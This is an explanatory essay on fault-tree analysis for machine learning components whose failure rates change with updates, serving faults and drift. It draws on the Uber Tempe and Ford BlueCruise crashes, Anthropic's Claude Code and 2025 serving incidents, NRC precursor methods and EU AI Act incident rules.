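# Failure rates that change: machine learning components in fault trees across updates and drift

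## Fault trees, constant failure rates and why learned components break the assumption

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to work out how a system can fail and how likely the failure is. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, such as a collision or the loss of a spacecraft, and works backwards through its causes to failures simple enough to be given their own probabilities. The method came out of US missile and aerospace programmes in the 1960s. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set it out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) updated that manual for NASA.

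Many of the probabilities in a typical fault tree rest on the assumption that each component fails at a constant rate. This assumption is often good enough for a valve or a relay, but it is much harder to defend for a machine learning component, meaning software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its makers retrain and replace it while it is in service, and the conditions it operates in change too. An investigator who wants a probability for "the perception software missed the obstacle" therefore has to specify the version of the software and the time.

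### One crash as a tree

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

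Most of the technical detail here comes from the NTSB's companion *Vehicle Automation Report*. The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and at each switch it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was about to cross the car's lane. The Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency brake was off because engaging Uber's software automatically disabled it.

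A stripped-down tree for this kind of crash looks like this:

```
Vehicle hits obstacle                          (top event)
└─ AND
   ├─ Perception missed the obstacle           (basic event)
   └─ Emergency brake did not act
      └─ OR
         ├─ Brake was off                      (basic event)
         └─ Brake was on but did not respond   (basic event)
```

The top event is the accident that the tree explains. Basic events are the failures at the bottom, and the analyst assigns each one a probability directly. The event above an AND gate happens only if every event below the gate happens, while for an OR gate any one of them is enough. A fuller tree for Tempe would also need the human operator, who took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and Uber's braking logic, which suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency.

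If the basic events are independent, their probabilities multiply under an AND gate. Under an OR gate they roughly add, as long as they are small (Stamatelatos and colleagues put the limit at about 0.1). Suppose, with invented numbers, that perception misses one obstacle in 1,000 and that a working emergency brake fails to respond to one in 50. With the brake on, the car hits one obstacle in 50,000. With the brake off, the OR gate passes up a probability of 1, so the AND gate multiplies perception's failure probability by 1 and the car hits one obstacle in 1,000. Changing that one setting means the car hits fifty times as many obstacles, even though the perception software is the same.

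However, independence is a strong assumption for two systems on the same car. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E, running Ford's hands-free driving system BlueCruise, drove into stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph. The data showed no braking by the driver or the car before either impact. Ford designed its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph because it was worried about cars braking for signs and overpasses. The emergency brake acts only when camera and radar together give high confidence in a hazard, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect that confidence in such conditions. Both systems therefore failed under the same circumstances. The AND gate should use the probability that the brake fails *given that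 perception has already missed the hazard*, which can be far higher than the brake's average failure probability.

### Rates, demands and exposure

For a part that runs continuously, the analyst usually starts from a failure rate (also called a hazard rate), which is the expected number of failures per hour or per mile at a given moment. To turn the rate into a probability, the analyst also needs the exposure, meaning the hours, miles or requests during which the part could have failed.

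Other parts sit idle until they are needed. A relief valve, for example, has to lift only when the pressure gets too high. The natural measure for such a part is its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on one randomly chosen request or situation.

Stamatelatos and colleagues use both in a worked example of a computer system on a 100-hour mission. Each processor fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, so its probability of failing during the mission is about 1%. They give the application software a fixed failure probability of 0.03 instead of a rate. They assumed this number for the example and did not link it to a particular release of the software or to how long it runs.

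The pfd suits perception software better, since every obstacle is a demand. Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest measuring an algorithm's exposure by the number of calls to it, or by miles driven for an autonomous vehicle. Multiplying the pfd by the number of demands per hour gives the failure rate. If a car meets two obstacles an hour and fails to detect one in 1,000, its failure rate is 0.002 per hour, or one failure every 500 hours. On an emptier road with one obstacle an hour, the same car's failure rate halves, although its pfd stays the same.

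### Why hardware engineers assume a constant rate

If a part fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it fails at some point during an exposure t is

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

This follows from dividing the exposure into n short slices. The part survives each slice with a probability of about 1 − λt/n, so it survives all of them with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−λt) as n grows. When λt is below about 0.1, the failure probability P is close to λt. For example, the Space Shuttle's failure data include a leaking burst disk with a rate of 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and an exposure of 217.5 hours, which gives a probability of about 0.0055.

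The failure rate of a typical system follows a bathtub-shaped curve as the system ages. It starts high because of manufacturing defects, falls to a flat level, then rises as parts wear out. Manufacturers run new parts before shipping them to weed out early failures (burn-in), and operators can replace old parts before the rate rises, which leaves the flat period. Stamatelatos and colleagues call the constant rate "the standard assumption" and say it requires that parts do not wear out and that burn-in caught every early failure.

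On the flat stretch, a part's age doesn't affect its chance of failing. A valve that has worked for 1,000 hours is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has worked for ten. Statisticians call this property memorylessness, and it lets engineers pool their data. If 500 identical valves each run for 2,000 hours and ten of them fail, the rate is ten failures per million valve-hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, regardless of which valve supplied which hour. Engineers can then apply that rate to a 501st valve that has never run. In the Shuttle data, the burst disks on three power units have the same part number, so they share a rate.

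Hardware failure rates can change too. The risk from the Shuttle's solid rocket boosters followed a bathtub curve within a burn of about two minutes, while the risk from the main engines stayed constant. But hardware engineers generally know which parts behave like this, and they have curves for them.

### Where software failures come from

Software does not wear out. A copy that has run for ten years is, barring a storage fault, bit for bit the copy that someone installed. Its faults are there from the first day, and they do nothing until an input arrives that triggers one. The randomness is in the inputs. Write p(x) for how often input x turns up, and let f(x) be 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it does not. Then

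pfd = Σ p(x) f(x)

(For a language model that picks its words partly at random, f(x) is a probability between 0 and 1.) This sum does not include age. The pfd stays constant as long as the program, which fixes f, and the mix of inputs, which fixes p, stay the same. If the inputs also arrive independently, the exponential formula holds as well for software as for a valve, though for a different reason.

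Pooling also has a different meaning here. Testing a thousand valves samples the variation in how valves turn out, but cars with the same software all carry the same faults. Driving a thousand of them for a year samples more roads and weather, not variation between copies of the software. Their data can be pooled this way only while every car runs the same software.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply the same condition to self-driving cars: a constant event rate may suit an unchanging vehicle under statistically unchanging conditions. Learned components in service tend to violate both halves of it, and there are several ways this happens:

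- Retraining changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and this can alter its answers on many inputs besides the ones the engineers wanted to fix.
- An over-the-air update replaces software in cars that customers already own, often including the tracking code and braking thresholds around the model.
- A changed prompt (the standing instructions given to a language model) or a changed setting makes the same weights produce different outputs, as when a stricter confidence threshold trades false alarms for misses.
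- A serving fault, meaning a fault in the machines or code that run the model for live requests, corrupts outputs although the weights are intact.
- Drift changes the inputs, or the right answers to them, while the component stays the same, so that cases it always got wrong come up more often or answers that used to be right become wrong.

### Steps and slopes

Updates change the failure rate in steps. When a car switches to a new software version, its miss rate jumps up or down. Serving faults also cause steps, up when the fault begins and down when someone repairs it, and sometimes only for the requests that reach the faulty machine. Drift more often changes the rate gradually, as when evenings get darker through the autumn or a new model of scooter spreads through a city, and no log entry marks the day the perception software became worse.

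Updates do not always appear as steps in the failure rate, or drift as slopes. If a manufacturer sends an update to a tenth of its cars each day, each car's failure rate changes in a step, but the fleet's average changes gradually over ten days. Drift can also change the rate suddenly, for instance at the first snowfall. The distinction is still useful because an investigator can split the record at the date of a step and keep the failures before and after it separate, whereas a slope has no obvious place to split.

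Pooling data from before and after a step in the failure rate gives a rate that describes neither version. Say a fleet drives a million miles on a version that fails once per 10,000 miles, then another million on a version that fails once per 50,000. The combined record contains 120 failures in two million miles, or one per 16,667. A longer record improves the estimate for a component with a constant failure rate, such as a valve, but here it only gives a more precise average of different versions.

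Judging by the tree above, a constant rate is a reasonable approximation only in special cases. Zhao and colleagues consider an argument for using one as a first approximation. Self-driving cars usually have simpler safety systems behind the learned ones, and these might keep the whole vehicle's accident rate roughly constant while the learned parts change. But under an AND gate, doubling perception's misses doubles the collisions, however good the brake is, unless the brake's own failure probability happens to fall enough to compensate. Otherwise, the total accident rate stays roughly constant only if other causes, such as tyre failures, account for most accidents.

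Compensation does happen, and it can mislead in the other direction. Zhao and colleagues point out that changing the learned part changes the set of failures that the safety system has to catch. In the invented example, perception missed one obstacle in 1,000 and the brake failed on one miss in 50, so the car hit one obstacle in 50,000. If an update halves the misses but removes only easy cases that the brake would have caught, perception now misses one obstacle in 2,000, the brake fails on one miss in 25, and the car still hits one obstacle in 50,000. Anyone who updated only the perception event in the tree would wrongly report that the risk had halved. An earlier study had found that crashes per mile looked constant over time, but Zhao and colleagues did not think this was enough to justify assuming a constant rate. For the rate at which human drivers had to take over from Waymo's test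 cars, they used growth models, which extrapolate a trend from past failures.

### Trees before and after an accident

Engineers build most fault trees before anything has gone wrong. These trees give the chance of the top event over some future exposure, to help people decide what to fix. Stamatelatos and colleagues distinguish this from diagnostic use, in which the tree helps find the likely causes of a top event that has already occurred. A diagnostic tree can also show how probable the event was beforehand, given the system as it stood.

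Both trees can use the same number for a valve, because a constant failure rate is the same before and after the accident. When the rate changes, the investigator has to establish which version the tree describes. The car in Tempe ran software version 2018.071.3p1. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed, removed the one-second suppression of braking, and left Volvo's emergency brake active during self-driving. Those changes affect both branches of the tree. Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018. Uber reported that the newer software would have classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started braking more than four seconds before that time.

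This replay is weak evidence about the overall miss rate because it is a single case, the company ran it itself, and its engineers had more reason to fix this case than any other. But it does show the problem with using the September version's numbers in the fault tree, which an investigator might do if that version had the best test data. The tree would make the crash look very unlikely because it would describe a different version of the car from the one that crashed.

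Sometimes the software version does not affect the outcome. Both Fords in the 2024 crashes ran BlueCruise 1.0, which had come with the cars and was still the latest version for them. The trade outlet CBT News reported that the NTSB board concluded the crashes would have happened even with an updated version. The board could reach that conclusion only after establishing which version the cars were running. For a learned component, the version number alone is not enough to establish what was running, since the same number can cover different prompts, settings or serving hardware.

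## Establishing which configuration was running

The investigator's first job is to list, with dates, every change that could have altered the component's behaviour, and to work out how much of the exposure each configuration handled. A configuration is everything that determines a learned component's behaviour at a given moment: the weights, prompt, settings, surrounding code, the hardware and software that run the model, and the routing that assigns requests to servers. A version is a configuration that someone has named or numbered, though the name usually covers only some of these parts.

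In January 2026, for instance, users of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 saw more errors for about two hours across two incidents. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) explains that mismatched server settings caused the company's routing system to overload some servers. A record of only the model's name would not have shown any change.

Two longer episodes at Anthropic show how much can vary under one model name. The company published the dates and affected models for both, details that outsiders rarely see, though neither episode was the kind of accident that usually leads to a fault tree.

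### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is a programming tool in which a Claude model reads, edits and runs code for the user. For about six weeks in spring 2026, users complained that it had become worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the symptoms varied widely with when people used the tool and which features they relied on. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes.

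On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers. On high, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits. Users disliked the change, and the company reversed it on April 7.

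On March 26, Anthropic released code meant to make it cheaper to resume a Claude Code session after a break of more than an hour. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with each new request, so that the reasons for its previous edits are available to it. The new code should have dropped the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it dropped all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the code dropped even the reasoning about the current step. The model became forgetful and repeated itself. The bug affected the same two models until Anthropic fixed it on April 10, in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code.

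On April 16, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt to make answers shorter. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The line affected Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which was released the same day. Anthropic removed it on April 20, in version 2.1.116.

For someone using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with the default settings, the record looks like this, with each day of a change counted under the new configuration:

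| Dates | Days | Reasoning effort | Sessions resumed after an hour | Length limits in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | 22 | Medium | Normal | No |
| March 26–April 6 | 12 | Medium | Lost earlier reasoning | No |
| April 7–9 | 3 | High | Lost earlier reasoning | No |
| April 10–15 | 6 | High | Normal | No |
| April 16–19 | 4 | High | Normal | Yes |

That makes five configurations in 47 days, all called Opus 4.6. Developers who used the same model directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were not affected by any of the three problems.

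The date alone does not identify the configuration either. Users could choose their own effort level, although most kept the default, and the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On March 30, some people were therefore running Opus 4.6 on high effort with its reasoning intact, while others were running it on medium effort with reasoning missing. The fix came in a numbered release, so a copy of Claude Code that had not yet been updated presumably still had the bug after April 10. To place a particular failure in the table, an investigator would need that session's log, including the Claude Code version number, the effort level and the length of any idle period.

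### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the problems

Anthropic began looking into the complaints in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's everyday use of Claude Code reproduced them. Part of the reason is that many staff used a build for testing new features instead of the public one. An experiment with message queuing, which ran only on the company's internal servers, made the lost-reasoning bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how the program displayed the model's thinking also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested public builds. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test, and the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

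A test result is therefore evidence about the configuration that the testers ran. If a manufacturer's test report gives only the model's name, an investigator should first ask for the prompt, settings and build used in the test. A clean result from an internal build would have provided little evidence about the configuration customers had in late March.

Anthropic missed the harm from the length limits for another reason. It tested them for several weeks, but the evaluations it ran showed no decline. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. An investigator could not put that figure into a fault tree, because Anthropic did not name the evaluation or say whether the drop was in percentage points, and because a change in a test score is not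 a probability of failure on users' work. Anthropic also attributed the harm to the length limits "in combination with other prompt changes", so the record needs the whole prompt on each date, not just the suspect lines.

A public changelog is a useful start, but it will be incomplete because it records what a company intended to change. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic executives first blamed the complaints on changes to waiting times and token use (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), and that the company had announced both in its public changelog. A bug that discards the model's reasoning on every turn will not appear in a changelog until someone finds it, so the investigator also needs the deployment records.

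### Misrouted requests in 2025

In the Claude Code episode, two people with the same build, settings and habits would have had the same configuration on the same day. Routing can give even these users different configurations, because two identical requests sent in the same second may go to different servers.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that ran Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic sells access to its models directly and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs them on three kinds of chip and tries to get equivalent results from each. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether that flexibility was worth the harm to development speed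 and customers.

From August 5, some requests for the model Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming feature, prompts of up to a million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, the system that spreads requests across servers, increased the number sent to the wrong servers. In the worst hour of August 31, the share reached 16%. It never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Customers on different platforms could therefore have had the same record, "Sonnet 4, August 31", but very different chances of reaching the wrong server.

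If each configuration v handled a share w_v of the exposure and has a failure probability p_v, the failure probability of a randomly chosen request is the exposure-weighted average

p̄ = Σ w_v p_v

where the shares add up to 1. Anthropic did not publish failure probabilities for correctly routed or misrouted requests, so suppose, with invented numbers, that they are 2% and 10%. While 0.8% of requests go astray, the average is 0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 10%, or about 2.06%. In the worst hour it is 0.84 × 2% + 0.16 × 10%, or 3.28%.

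Anthropic gave the share at the start and in the worst hour, but not for the days around that hour. The table below assumes that the share stayed at 0.8% until the load-balancing change and never fell below that afterwards, and that traffic was equal every day. It stops before September 4, when Anthropic began to roll out the fix.

| Sonnet 4 in 2025 | Days | Share misrouted | Average failure probability (from invented rates) |
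|---|---|---|---|
| August 5–28 | 24 | 0.8% | 2.06% |
| August 29–September 3 | 6 | 0.8% to 16% | 2.06% to 3.28% |
| Whole period | 30 | 0.8% to 3.84% | 2.06% to 2.31% |

Applying the worst hour's rate to all six later days gives an upper limit for the whole period: (24 × 0.8% + 6 × 16%) / 30 = 3.84%. The true share must be lower if traffic was the same each day, but if traffic was heavier at the end of August, those days should count for more. An investigator with the routing log could count the requests and would need neither assumption.

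The choice of period also matters, because the month's average would be too low for a failure in the worst hour of August 31. If the log shows that the failed request itself went to the wrong server, the relevant number is the invented 10%, and no average is needed.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly the fault affected users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted, much higher than the percentage of requests misrouted, because each person sends many. Routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the follow-ups were likely to go there too, and failures would have come in runs. A system that guarded against errors by asking the model again would often have reached the same wrong server. The two attempts therefore could not be treated as independent inputs to an AND gate, much like the cruise control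 and emergency brake in the Ford crashes.

### Faults that depend on the machine

The table leaves out the two other faults because Anthropic did not publish how often they occurred. On August 25, Anthropic put a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Users on Bedrock and Vertex AI were not affected. In the last days of August, a Sonnet 4 request sent directly to Anthropic could therefore be affected by this fault or the one in the table.

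The remaining fault had a longer history. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then picks one, usually at random from among the likelier ones. Claude calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits to run faster. Different steps could then give different results for which token was the most probable, and sometimes that token was dropped altogether. Anthropic's engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results.

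McAllister reports that this bug definitely affected the model Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a chip processes together). Whether it appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

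An investigator therefore learns very little from replaying a failed request once and getting a good answer. The replay has to run many times, on the same kind of chip and under a similar load, and even then the original conditions may be impossible to recreate. The episode is also a reason to start the record well before the first complaint, since one of the changes that mattered was the removal of an eight-month-old patch.

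### What to preserve

After an incident, the operator and the company that supplies the model should save the following before anyone changes anything:

- **Weights.** The supplier can keep the file itself. A customer who reaches the model over the internet can usually keep only a snapshot identifier, a name that always refers to the same weights.
- **Prompt.** This means the full text that the model received, including the standing instructions and any earlier conversation. In the Claude Code episode, a copy of what the user typed would not have shown that the model's reasoning was missing.
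- **Settings.** The values sent with the request matter more than the documented defaults, because users can override defaults and companies change them.
- **Code.** The record should give the exact revision of the software around the model and of the software that runs it, with any temporary patches.
- **Routing log.** It should show which machine handled the request and what that machine was running at the time.
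- **Input and output.** For a car the input is the sensor recording, like the one Uber replayed after the Tempe crash. The original output is worth keeping because a later run may not reproduce it.

Saving inputs can conflict with privacy. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, and this kept them from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the 2025 faults. A company can reduce the conflict by deciding in advance who may open stored inputs after an incident and how long to keep them.

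In a staged rollout, cars or servers change at different times, so the record should use the installation time from each machine's own log rather than the release date. For example, Anthropic began to deploy its routing fix on September 4, 2025 and finished two weeks later, so for part of that time the configuration depended on the platform.

Changes on a supplier's servers may leave no trace at the customer's end. When complaints jumped on August 29, 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, and its customers had no way to know about it. Customers can partly address this problem by sending the model a fixed set of questions every day and keeping the answers. These answers show roughly when a change happened, though a statistical test is needed to tell a real change from chance. In response to the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality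 evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

Suppliers also retire models, after which a customer can no longer run them, even with the right snapshot identifier. Unless the supplier has kept the weights and will run them for the investigation, the investigator has only the stored outputs. If the logs are gone too, the investigator has to infer the configuration from indirect evidence.

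Finally, clocks and dates can differ between records. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.0* (2025) reproduces a notice of a fault that started at 22:30 Pacific time, which is 5:30 UTC the next day. Official accounts can also give different dates. Anthropic's status page notice, *Model output quality* (2025), dates a bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5. The company's later postmortem puts the Haiku 3.5 repair on September 4, and gives both August 25 and August 26 for the code change that exposed the compiler bug. Time zones might explain a gap of one day, but the published date ranges don't include them. It is safest to convert every log to UTC, check the clocks against an event that appears in more than one log, and mark the hours around each change as uncertain.

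### The EU rule against altering the evidence

Companies may need to change a system quickly after an incident to keep the fault from hurting someone else, but the repair can destroy the configuration that the investigator needs to examine. *Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act (in the European Commission's consolidated text) addresses this problem for serious incidents with high-risk AI systems. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, must report such an incident within 15 days of learning of it. It has 10 days if someone has died, and two days for the most widespread incidents and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

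Under Article 73(6), the provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it may not carry out any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". Once it has informed them, it may alter the system, and the rule does not explicitly require it to keep a copy of the old configuration. The rule also applies only after an incident, when a routing log that the provider never kept cannot be recovered. A provider that routinely saves every configuration can repair the fault quickly and still have the evidence.

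Under *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, most of the Act, including Article 73, has applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems and set out their providers' main obligations will not apply until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU product laws listed in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these rules, partly because the technical standards were late.

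Article 73(6) therefore already applies formally, but it will probably have little practical effect until the high-risk rules begin. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not list high-risk systems among the areas where enforcement started in August 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on serious incidents repeats the restriction on altering a system. The final version had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed the Act's progress in summer 2026. For now, an investigator who wants the old configuration preserved should request this in writing on the first day, or have a contract that already requires it.

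## Choosing the version a retrospective fault tree should credit

Crediting a version means using its failure probability for the component's basic event. A learned component has at least five candidate versions, and the right one depends on what the investigator wants to know.

Suppose a carmaker releases version 1.0 of its perception software after a safety assessment. Version 1.1 introduces a defect. Version 1.2 improves something else but keeps the defect, and a car running it hits a pedestrian. The company then removes the defect in version 1.3. In the year before the crash, version 1.0 handled 60% of the obstacles that the fleet met, 1.1 handled 10% and 1.2 handled 30%. The emergency brake fails to act on one miss in 50, whichever version is running. With invented miss rates, the tree gives these results:

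| Question | Version to credit | Obstacles missed | Obstacles hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely was this crash? | 1.2, running at the time | 1 in 500 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Was the safety claim sound? | 1.0, assessed before release | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| What risk did the fleet run? | The mix of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 43,500 |
| Where did the cause enter? | 1.1, which introduced the defect | 1 in 400 | 1 in 20,000 |
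| Could it happen again? | 1.3, with the patch | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

Every row is correct for its own question, but the highest collision probability is ten times the lowest. Someone could therefore make the crash look like a freak event by picking the bottom row, or inevitable by picking the row above it.

### What each version is good for

To estimate how likely this crash was, the fault tree should credit the exact configuration running at the time. If the car had an unusual setting, a failure rate for version 1.2 with default settings is wrong. Version 1.2's rate of one collision per 25,000 obstacles is also misleading as a test of the safety claim of one per 100,000, because the assessors never examined that version. It overstates the fleet's risk over the year as well, since most of the driving was on version 1.0.

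To judge the safety claim, the investigator needs version 1.0 and the evidence the assessors had at the time. A single crash is poor evidence against the claim, even if the assessed version was running. If version 1.0 really hits one obstacle in 100,000 and the fleet meets 200,000 obstacles, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − exp(−2), or 86%. The company may still have been wrong to keep relying on the assessment after updates had replaced the software it covered. Using version 1.0's failure rate in the fault tree for the crash would repeat that mistake and make the crash look only a quarter as likely as it was.

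An insurer or regulator who wants to know how many collisions to expect from the whole fleet over the year needs the exposure-weighted mix, which here is 0.6 × 1/2,000 + 0.1 × 1/400 + 0.3 × 1/500, or about one miss in 870 obstacles. But no car ever ran the mix, and it understates the miss probability for the crash by more than 40%. It is also out of date for next year, because it includes versions that the fleet no longer uses.

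Identifying the version that introduced the defect helps an investigator find out what went wrong in development. The update from 1.0 to 1.1 added one miss per 500 obstacles, so the investigator can ask what the engineers changed and why their tests did not catch it. The fault tree for the crash should not credit version 1.1, however, because 1.2 had already changed the miss rate again. A defect may also have little effect until a later update. In Anthropic's compiler episode, the deeper bug did little until engineers removed the workaround that had been hiding it, so the record should include both when the bug was introduced and when the workaround was removed.

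A fault tree used to decide whether the cars can go back on the road should credit the patched version. But recurrence depends on the whole system, and companies often change several parts of it at once. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the Tempe crash, it had two people in each car instead of one, according to the NTSB. It also drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before. A tree for recurrence should include these changes as well as the new software. If Uber had later gone back to one operator and 45 mph, the tree would no longer have applied, even if the software had stayed the same.

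### The hindsight problem

The probability of a crash is 1 given everything investigators now know about it. If the analyst marks "perception missed the obstacle" and "emergency brake did not act" as having happened, the AND gate returns 1 for every version of the software. A retrospective probability is informative only if the analyst treats some known facts as still uncertain.

The analyst has to choose which facts to take as given when calculating a probability. For the invented crash, the probability of a collision was 1 in 25,000 when the car was about to meet an obstacle, 1 in 50 once the software had missed the obstacle, and 1 once the brake had failed too. All three are correct, so a report that gives a probability should also list the facts taken as given.

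The description of the obstacle matters in the same way. Version 1.2 misses one obstacle in 500 on average, but it might miss one in 20 pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk at night. For such a pedestrian, the collision probability is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 25,000. The analyst could keep adding details, such as the bicycle, the dark coat and the position of the streetlights. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, a complete description brings the probability back to 1, because the software either fails on that exact input or does not. The analyst could sensibly stop at the most specific type of situation that the company could have described and tested before the crash.

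### How the nuclear industry analyses near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has dealt with this problem for decades. In 1978 a review group urged it to use more operating data when assessing risk, and an inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island made a similar recommendation. The NRC responded by creating a programme to estimate how close events at nuclear plants come to damaging the reactor core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the programme. The NRC's handbook, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), gives the detailed rules and draws on analyses of more than 900 such events.

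Analysts start from an existing risk model of the plant, made of fault trees and accident sequences, and change only what the event requires. If something has set off an emergency, such as a loss of power from the grid, they give that event a probability of 1 and calculate the conditional core damage probability. In the notation of the NRC, this is

CCDP = P(core damage | event)

If equipment was broken or degraded but nothing set off an emergency, they calculate how much the condition increased the probability of core damage while it lasted:

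ΔCDP = CDP with the condition − CDP at baseline

For the baseline, the NRC assumes the affected equipment had its normal, or "nominal", failure probability over the same period. An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least 10⁻⁶, with a higher threshold for some reactor shutdowns. If the result is at least 10⁻³, the event counts as a significant precursor.

When a component has failed outright, analysts set its basic event to TRUE, meaning that it happened. They give a degraded component a higher failure probability, ideally based on an engineering analysis. Most other components keep their nominal probabilities, including those that worked during the incident, because a generator that started successfully could have failed. The NRC calls this the "failure memory approach". If analysts also treated the successes as certain, every near miss would have a zero probability of core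 damage.

One example is the Catawba 2 reactor in February 1996. A transformer shorted out during a storm and cut off outside power, and the breaker on an emergency generator failed to close for almost two and a half hours. The NRC puts the conditional core damage probability at 2 × 10⁻³, even though the core was unharmed.

The same method works for a near miss on the road. If version 1.2 fails to detect a pedestrian and the emergency brake stops the car, the analyst sets that failure to TRUE, leaves the brake's failure probability at 1 in 50, and reports a 2% chance of a collision. The method needs changes for an actual crash. The NRC leaves Three Mile Island off its list of significant precursors because the core was damaged. The investigator of a crash has to go back at least one step in the sequence of events and treat a failure that happened as uncertain.

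The rule about nominal probabilities has an exception. When one of several similar components fails, analysts raise the failure probabilities of the others, since the cause might affect them too. In an NRC example with three emergency diesel generators, the probability of losing all three with a shared cause involved is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ beforehand. After one generator has failed, it rises to 3.9 × 10⁻³, about 37 times as high. Analysts are not allowed to cancel this increase just because the other two generators pass a test afterwards.

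The handbook also has rules for failures that began at an unknown time. Suppose a standby pump passed its test on June 1 and failed the next one on July 1. If it broke as the crew shut it down after the June test, analysts count the whole interval t between the tests as downtime. If it could have broken at any point in the interval, they count t/2. If they don't know how it broke, they count the full t. In each case they normally add the repair time, and they usually cap the total at one year, even for a design fault that has been there longer.

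### Applying the nuclear rules to a software update

Setting an observed failure to TRUE carries over easily to machine learning components, and so does the rule for failures that nobody can reproduce. If a component fails when the plant needs it and then works in every later test, NRC analysts still set the failure to TRUE, although they may allow for a quick recovery. Investigators should do the same when a language model gives a wrong answer that does not recur on replay.

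The nominal probabilities are harder to transfer. The NRC's plant models use industry-average data, which exist because many plants have similar pumps and valves. No such average exists for version 1.2 of one company's perception software. The software's nominal probability depends on which version the analyst credits, so the nuclear rule cannot be used to choose the version.

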